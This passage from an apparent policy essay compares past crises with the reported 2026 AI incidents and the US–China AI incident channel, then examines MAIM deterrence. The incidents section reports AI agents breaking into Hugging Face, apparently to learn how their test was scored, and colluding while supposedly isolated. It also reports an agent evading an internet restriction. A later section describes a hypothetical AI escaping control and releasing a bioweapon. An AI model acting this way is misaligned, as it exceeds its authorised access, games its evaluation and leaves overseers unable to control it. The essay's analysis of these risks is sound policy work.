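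*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., Chatham House, March 2026) names four factors instead. The first is framing, or whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or a common threat. The second is authority, or whether officials or experts accepted as legitimate can decide quickly and get around the usual vetoes. The third is pathways, the mandates, forums and emergency procedures that turn a decision into action. The fourth is incentives, or whether enough of the important parties gain from a reform to keep it in place.

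The two lists overlap, since pathways include existing institutions and incentives are much the same as political alignment. They differ in how much depends on the event itself. A clear cause and cross-border harm are facts about what happened, while framing is partly what politicians do. Wilkinson and colleagues note, for example, that British policymakers framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which let them use resources they could not otherwise have used. Authority has no counterpart among the five conditions, and it is the hardest of the four factors to apply between countries, because nobody can overrule another government the way a finance minister with emergency powers can overrule a bank. In 1986 the IAEA's staff could draft a convention quickly but could not make any state sign it.

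Most of the five conditions have at least one exception in the table. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole. The Cuban missile crisis did too little cross-border harm to explain the hotline, though the prospect of such harm was enough. The two navies had no standing institution for collisions at sea. Political alignment was present in every successful case, but this is nearly true by definition, because the main evidence for alignment is that governments signed. Alignment would be a more useful condition if someone could measure it in advance. In August 1962, for example, it would have been hard to predict that Khrushchev would propose a partial test ban within a year.

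### The financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

Wilkinson and colleagues base their findings on three crises outside weapons and nuclear power. One was the financial crisis of 2007–08, in which more than $2 trillion of asset value disappeared and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries responded with loans, guarantees and bailouts. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic cooperation, and the Basel III rules required banks to hold more capital. Regulators also began scoring banks on their importance to the world economy. Banks that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

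The paper attributes this response to four things: the harm reached all the major economies, experts understood how it spread, institutions already existed, and a few officials had the power to act fast. It adds that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the new rules. The crisis had clearly started in the American mortgage market, but this did not prevent cooperation, just as Soviet responsibility for Chernobyl had not. Cooperation may suffer more when countries dispute who is to blame than when the blame is clear.

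WannaCry, the ransomware attack of May 2017, locked computer files, demanded payment in bitcoin and caused an estimated $8 billion of damage worldwide. It affected more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread on the first day by registering a web domain. Investigators later blamed a group linked to North Korea. Britain put its response to cyberattacks under more central control, and the attack helped governments make clearer that hospitals should be off limits, though they had been developing such norms at the UN since at least 2015. No major new international institution followed.

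One explanation for the weak international result is that no body had jurisdiction. Another, simpler one is that each organisation could protect itself by updating its computers, because the attackers used a known flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. American engineers had likewise fixed their own false alarms without a treaty. Countries have little reason to seek an agreement on harm that crosses borders if each can easily remove its own exposure.

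COVID-19 was different because no country could easily protect itself alone. Estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that official counts missed, range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet governments chose their own responses, from Sweden's mostly voluntary measures to China's mass quarantines, and rich countries secured vaccines for themselves first. The World Health Organization could not enforce a common response.

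The paper concludes from these cases that crises which hurt all the major powers equally offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance, but also that responses to narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate. These lessons seem to conflict, but they can both be true if narrow crises bring quick cooperation between experts and only broad ones move heads of government. COVID-19 was a global crisis, however, and the paper attributes the failure to cooperate to mistrust and rivalry.

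### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a treaty called the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, 64 months after WHO declared an international emergency. But governments left one of the hardest parts to a later annex, which is supposed to set up a system in which countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies make with them. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish this annex. They did not finish it by the May 2026 Assembly and asked for up to another year.

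The dispute is over access to pathogen data and to the vaccines made from it. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences. If nobody knows which company used a sequence, it is hard to hold that company to any promise to share its vaccine. Developing countries would then give up their data with no guarantee of receiving anything in return.

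Talks in September 2026 also left several more basic points unsettled. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom the system's advisory group would report to. Delegates told him that positions were converging and that they saw no reason to rush. In November governments repeated their aim of finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

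All countries remain vulnerable to the next pandemic, but they still cannot agree on how to divide the costs and benefits of preparing for it. The ozone negotiators had the same problem with China and India until industrial countries offered to pay. Mutual vulnerability gives countries a reason to want an agreement, but it can also strengthen the bargaining position of a country whose cooperation the others need.

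### Starting a regime and keeping it alive

Levy and colleagues treat the formation of a regime and its survival as separate questions, and ask whether a regime can outlast the circumstances that created it. Young (1982) makes a similar division. In his account, regimes arise spontaneously, through negotiation or by imposition, and can later change because of internal contradictions, shifts in power or outside forces.

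The cases support this separation. The Cuban missile crisis helps explain why the hotline began in 1963, but the hotline still mattered in 1984, so it must have had other reasons to exist. The ABM Treaty did not need a crisis to begin. It ended because the United States had become more worried about countries outside the treaty, which was one of Young's outside forces. Iraq exposed a gap in the NPT's safeguards, which was a weakness within the regime itself.

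After a shock, governments may be better at repairing a regime than at founding one. Exporting countries responded to India's 1974 nuclear test faster than governments reached any agreement in the table. But governments took six years to repair the regime after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, so an existing regime does not guarantee a fast response.

Mutual vulnerability only partly explains why regimes last. The hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea survived very bad relations while both sides remained vulnerable. But the ABM Treaty and New START ended even though the United States and Russia could still destroy each other, and the Antarctic Treaty has lasted with hardly any mutual vulnerability. Most of the durable agreements required little sacrifice, let each party see what the others were doing, or did both. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban, which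 gave other governments almost no way to check compliance. Satellites could check compliance with the ABM Treaty well, but the United States withdrew because it wanted to build the missile defenses the treaty prohibited.

### How far the cases can be trusted

People who write about regimes tend to choose cases in which a shock led to a famous treaty. Suppose that 20 of 40 dangerous technologies have a serious accident, and that states create regimes for six of those 20 and for six of the 20 that never have one. The rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so the accidents made no difference. But a historian who studied only the six accidents that led to regimes would find that every accident studied was followed by a regime.

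Wilkinson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including COVID-19, a failure. But all three of their cases begin with a crisis, so they can show whether crises lead to regimes, but not whether a regime can form without one. The table includes some cases without shocks, but most of its cases are well-known treaties. Technologies that had neither an accident nor a treaty are missing, and nobody has a full list of them.

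The cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia were central to most of them. The hotline and the test ban followed the same crisis, the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty, and governments modelled the chemical weapons inspectorate on the IAEA. In his preface to the survey by Levy and colleagues, David Victor wrote that researchers had tested their ideas on single cases or small samples, and that the results were hard to apply elsewhere because so many other influences were left uncontrolled. His project planned a database of many environmental regimes to address this problem.

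Political changes make it harder to draw conclusions from this small sample. Chernobyl happened a year after Gorbachev came to power, the test ban coincided with the Soviet quarrel with China, and states finished the chemical weapons convention just after the Cold War ended. In each case, either the shock or the political change could explain the outcome. Comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl, which came before the same agency seven years apart, has the same problem because the Soviet leadership had changed in between.

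Counting only signed agreements also leaves out unwritten restraint. Levy and colleagues call such arrangements tacit regimes and give the superpowers' spheres of influence after 1945 as an example. But if tacit regimes are included, a scholar may infer an unwritten rule from states' behaviour and then use that rule to explain the same behaviour.

Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to correct, because leaders may have concealed near-misses that led to no agreement. If six of twelve public near-misses led to an agreement, the apparent rate would be one in two. If another twelve were kept secret and led to no agreement, the true rate would be one in four, but historians could not know this until the files were opened.

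## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

The public did not learn what happened aboard the submarine B-59 for more than thirty years. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several serious failures of their systems within weeks or months. That September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The case is still in progress, so it can show how governments first react but not whether a lasting regime will follow.

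### What went wrong

The largest incident began on 11 July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human direction.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

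On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. In Australia, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the federal government learned of it late.

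| Incident | What happened | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Agents broke into a company | The victim disclosed it, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Models broke into three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Medicare portal | An agent gained access | Canberra received late notice |
| US government websites, summer | OpenAI's agents probed them | OpenAI disclosed it in September |
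| OpenAI training run, 20 September | An agent got round an internet restriction and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI reported it and stopped the run |

The intrusions into Hugging Face and the three organisations did limited harm. The agent that reached an outside chatbot is not known to have harmed anyone. It is debatable whether any of these events was a near-miss in the sense used for Cuba, because nobody has shown that a catastrophe was close. They are better evidence that developers can lose control of their agents for days without knowing it.

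Another event fits the Cold War pattern better. Lonergan's analysis for War on the Rocks (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly almost "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring, during the American military operation against Iran. The danger came from people who might have believed the report, not from an escaped agent. Officers in 1979 might similarly have believed NORAD's computers.

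### Pauses and a voluntary accord

The companies responded first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Six days later it began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

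After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI went further and paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools, including training and testing. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

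The companies lost time in a competitive market by pausing, which suggests that they took the incidents seriously. But each company decided for itself when to pause and resume, and none had promised its rivals or a government that it would follow a common rule.

In mid-September President Trump was still rejecting new guardrails for AI. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. A federal regulator backed the peer review among American nuclear utilities, but the accord gives no official comparable power over AI companies.

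### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments had first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that both sides called the talks constructive but produced no joint statement or specific project. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed.

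Trump and Xi revived the talks at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, where they agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the time, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* links the timing to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because hackers might exploit it.

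In September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed an alert system in which each side would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency". The White House announced the result late on 25 September, and China published its own account the next day. The table draws on the American text as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and on Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

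| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

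The texts match closely on substance, which suggests that officials had agreed on the main points, but they use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "AI". China's account of the leaders' conversation also included a promise to jointly prevent the misuse of AI and a statement that AI must stay under human control.

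The two governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the American announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have the central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

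Accounts also differ on whether the November exchange would be the first. Yeni Şafak called it inaugural, but both governments' texts refer to a "next" exchange. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry had already said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the September trade talks, which would make the November exchange the second.

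### Did the incidents cause the agreement?

The dates rule out the simplest version of that claim. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had broken into at least one organisation by then, but the company did not disclose this until 30 July, so the breach is unlikely to have influenced the summit. On 21 July, Reuters reported plans for the talks (Asia Times, 2026). OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents only one day earlier, too recently for the plans to have been a response.

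The diplomatic calendar probably also encouraged the talks. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and each gave officials a deadline and a reason to have something to announce. Manulak found that anniversaries did the same for environmental treaties. Chinese state media and commentators suggested another motive, which probably mattered less. According to Asia Times's summary of their views, Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This explanation flatters China and does not account for an alert channel.

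The incidents may have had more influence on the incident channel. In May, Bessent spoke mainly of keeping models from non-state actors. Public accounts of an alert system date from September, after two months of disclosures, and by late that month he was also listing uncontrollable autonomous agents among the possible subjects for discussion. This fits the view that the incidents changed the agenda of talks that would have happened anyway. The hotline had a similar history, since the idea was older than the Cuban missile crisis. But the evidence for 1963 includes the leaders' private letters, while for 2026 there are only public remarks, in which Bessent justified the channel as a way to provide transparency between competitors rather than as a response to any particular accident.

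### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should protect against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

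The United States and China kept competing in the meantime. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff (2026)). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's version of Xi's remarks contained only the general principle, and a spoken account from the US side alone is weak evidence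 that both governments made this commitment.

The next day, Trump announced at the White House that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, so the announcement was at least a change of tone. He was under pressure at the time over a series of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace his cyber director. KJZZ did not report that AI had caused the outages.

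It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, but by 21 November neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting between officials, a list of participants or an agreed text. If the Shenzhen conversation was the promised exchange, its known results were a restated principle, Bessent's account of a military commitment and a plan for guardrails.

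The two militaries hold separate talks on avoiding crises. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Global Times, the Chinese defence ministry said on 13 November that this was the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication, though some reports called it the first of its kind. Naval officers from both countries also met in Shanghai in the week of the summit, under the 1998 maritime safety accord. They reviewed how well ships and aircraft had followed agreed rules of behaviour during the year. The AI dialogue has no agreed rules to review yet.

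### The channel and the 1963 hotline

Journalists have compared the AI channel with the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the comparison makes the newer arrangement sound stronger than it is.

| | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published terms | A memorandum on routes, equipment and languages | A brief mention in each government's statement |
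| When to use it | In an emergency, as the leaders judge | For undefined incidents |
| Who answers | Staffed terminals, with prompt delivery to the leader | Not announced |
| Who holds the facts | Mostly governments and their armed forces | Mostly private companies |
| Time since agreement | In operation after 71 days | Not reported to be in operation after 57 days |

The AI channel is not late by the standard of the 1963 hotline. It has no public contact point, but that may be temporary. It is hard to guess which agency will be responsible, because the US Treasury secretary negotiated the channel, and in China both the commerce and foreign ministries have spoken for the dialogue.

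The missing definition of an incident matters more for the AI channel than it would have for the hotline. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew they were in a crisis and needed a faster way to talk. Through the AI channel, one government is supposed to tell the other about something it may not know. That makes the channel more like the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl, whose weakest point was its vague threshold for reporting. Without a threshold, American officials could reasonably have decided that the attack on Hugging Face was a domestic matter between two companies.

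They would also have had to learn about it from OpenAI. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July. Even if the channel had existed and OpenAI had told Washington at once, Beijing could not have received an alert naming the source before then. METR and OpenAI published their full reports on 26 August. An agreement between governments can't shorten the initial nine-day delay, which depends on how closely a company monitors its own systems.

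Companies have reasons to keep quiet about an incident, since it may bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A government might also hesitate to warn a rival that its own companies' agents have broken into a well-defended system, because the rival would learn what those agents can do. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms inspections.

### Confidence-building or disease reporting?

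Lonergan thinks the agreement should be judged as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. It does not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them or provide for verification. She thinks it can still reduce the chance that AI leads the two countries into a war neither wants. Military staffs may use AI to interpret intelligence or suggest responses, and she cites research in which some language models were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A quick explanation from one country could stop the other from acting on a false report.

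She also notes that an existing channel can be extended to new dangers. The United States and Russia extended their nuclear risk reduction centres to cyber incidents in 2013, and President Obama used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The example only partly supports her case, because Obama was complaining about a deliberate Russian act that American agencies had discovered, while a government using the AI channel would often have to report a failure by one of its own companies.

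Lonergan acknowledges that such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Governments may also come to treat the talks as an end in themselves. She still sees a benefit when a state breaks a voluntary practice, because the change may be an early warning.

Others argue that disease reporting is a better model than a hotline. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require each country to keep a contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. Officials must notify WHO within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them.

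A similar test for AI would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was serious and unexpected, even if it had harmed nobody outside the United States. It would also address the problem that companies hold the facts governments need. In public health, doctors and laboratories report to national authorities, which then report to WHO. The US–China channel covers only exchanges between the two governments and leaves each country to decide how companies report to its own government. Reporting to an international body would also include third countries. Australia is not a party to the channel, so the channel could not have helped its government learn sooner about the access to its Medicare portal.

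Disease reporting has its own serious weaknesses. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a local health authority's website, not from a formal notification by China. Countries that report early also risk trade and travel bans. The model needs a common body as well, which Kratsios has ruled out and China wants the United Nations to provide. A bilateral channel is therefore what the two governments could agree on in 2026. They could still borrow the contact point, the four questions and the 24-hour limit without creating an international organisation.

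## Whether rival AI powers are vulnerable to each other

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in 2026, but not on how much danger they pose to each other. Neither government is likely to accept limits on AI unless it thinks the other's AI could do it serious harm. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missiles and estimate what they would do to its cities. The danger from a rival's AI is harder to judge because most of it would come from systems that nobody has built yet.

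The dispute is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system might use it to dominate its rivals, so they would want to deter it from trying. A state that lost control of one might harm every country, including itself.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the major powers can already disable each other's most ambitious AI projects. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

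The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with the fear that advanced AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly", for instance by helping it find its rivals' nuclear submarines or make missile defence work. The fastest route would be what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A company might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

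A foreign government would have reason to fear a rival's bid for AI dominance whether it succeeded or failed. The rival state might dominate everyone else if its developers kept control of their system, and everyone might die if they lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any major power would sabotage such a project rather than wait for the outcome, and that because every government can foresee this, none should expect its own bid to succeed.

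The sabotage would probably start with spying. Hackers or bribed insiders could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. The developers might blame bad luck, since training runs are unpredictable. If covert methods failed, the attacker could openly disrupt a data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike it with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

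This threat can deter a rival only if the government making it can detect a dangerous project in time, reach it, and tell when it has become dangerous enough to attack. The rival must also believe the government would attack. Weaknesses in these conditions compound. If a government has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the project, an 80 per cent chance of being able to stop it and a 50 per cent chance of being willing to try, the rival faces only a 32 per cent chance of successful sabotage.

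Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the balance to maintain itself. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help governments tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, which they compare to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. They see the stand-off as temporary, and hope that fear of sabotage will give states a reason to open their projects to inspection.

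### Can a government see, reach and judge a rival's project?

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in ways that make each of these conditions harder to meet.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | A project that might bring dominance or escape control |
| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How it knows the line has been crossed | Warning systems and explosions | Intelligence about research |
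| What keeps the threat credible | Forces that survive a first strike | Continued access to the rival's projects |
| What would undermine it | A disarming strike or missile defence | Hidden, dispersed or fortified projects |

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts a clear red line first among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, also holds that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line. It finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

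The most obvious red line would be AI research without human involvement, but companies could approach it gradually. AI agents already do much of the engineering. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. A government might then never see a moment that justified an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they list the definition of thresholds among the "wicked" problems that states will have to keep revisiting.

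They are more confident about detection. They think spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in office software or a phone, and satellites can see very large data centres. But intelligence about a company's work would also have to be accurate enough to justify an attack. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large training runs are dangerous, and spies correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous runs but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They would flag 18 dangerous runs and 98 harmless ones, so about five in six attacks would hit a harmless project.

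A state could also try to protect its project by building the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to expand and still vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

That reply works better against one enormous project than against many scattered ones. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks might reach more of them, but nobody knows how long the damage would last. Dispersal may also become easier as better algorithms reduce the computing power developers need.

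### Sabotage and the danger of war

Secrecy weakens covert sabotage as a deterrent, though sabotage seems safer than a missile strike. The developers may blame a failed training run on bad luck, in which case their government learns nothing about its rival's resolve. If they discover the sabotage, the government may feel it has to retaliate.

In the 2025 essay collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race either, because it might gladly accept damage to its own AI projects in return for damaging better ones. However, attacks small enough to conceal may do too little damage to be worthwhile.

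Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Each superpower could safely wait because it could retaliate even after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM waiting is dangerous because a rival that completes a superintelligence may be able to block any later attack. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but accepts that they do not trust each other enough to rely on promises alone. They would also watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind and protect their infrastructure. He and Hendrycks therefore give opposite advice about whether to fortify data centres. Fortification could calm both sides if progress is gradual, because it would make a surprise attack less tempting, but if one project could suddenly leap ahead,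 it might look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

In response to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the prediction that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they perceived as an imminent threat to their survival, and argues that stabilising measures are needed to manage this. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* likewise treats the original argument as a forecast. Reading it this way partly answers the complaint that sabotage would be reckless, since governments sometimes do reckless things. But even if a government would attack in desperation, the prospect of an attack would not necessarily deter its rivals.

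Historical support for the forecast is limited. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China still tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that either the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could be especially dangerous.

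### Would the winner escape nuclear vulnerability?

MAIM's starting point is that a rival with superintelligence could threaten a nuclear power's survival. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts this in his essay for Perry World House. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, to cover superintelligence as well. He argues that a state could escape nuclear vulnerability only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces in one attack or building an almost perfect defence.

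A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal. The rival could use decoys and move its forces at random, and even a very intelligent system cannot predict random movements that it has no information about. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory.

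Fearon also thinks an economic lead would bring less power than it did before nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its bombs make invading it extremely risky for the United States. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome.

If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race would be less helpless than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and governments would have less reason to race or to sabotage each other. His argument is persuasive about invasion but less reassuring about economic decline or political subversion. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument doesn't address the fear of losing control of them.

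Mueller adds that leaders act on their expectations, which may be wrong. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might still attack. He therefore advises the country in the lead, presumably the United States, not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Such restraint would be hard to enforce, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

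Two other contributors disagree about whether speed makes this problem worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about who has achieved what, so faster and more open development might be stabilising. Miles Brundage expects a fast race to make developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on rivals staying open under pressure, when they have the most reason to be secretive.

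### Why shared danger may not lead to arms control

Even if both governments wanted limits on AI, they might not be able to verify compliance. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart and both sectors use it widely. Inspections could expose commercial as well as military secrets, which worsens the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Inspecting a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveals little about a country's other weapons because the station is a separate facility.

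One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through digital watermarks or separate hardware. Policy choices have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the rockets remained above ground.

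A cartel of this kind could make some weapons easier to monitor, but it would do less to address loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came from a company's own tests and had no military label for monitors to check.

There is also a political obstacle. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be. By 1972 the superpowers at least agreed that building missile defences could lead to more missiles, but Washington and Beijing have no comparable understanding about data centres.

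### Loss of control as a shared hazard

An AI system that escaped human control could harm its maker's rivals without anyone intending it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one that copies itself to data centres around the world, steals money to fund itself and eventually releases a biological weapon. This scenario is speculative, but a computer worm or an engineered disease would not stop at a border. Fearon sees a more immediate common interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, much as the superpowers wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

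Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each would benefit from sharing safety methods even without a treaty. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Reactor operators had a similar reason to share their experience after Chernobyl.

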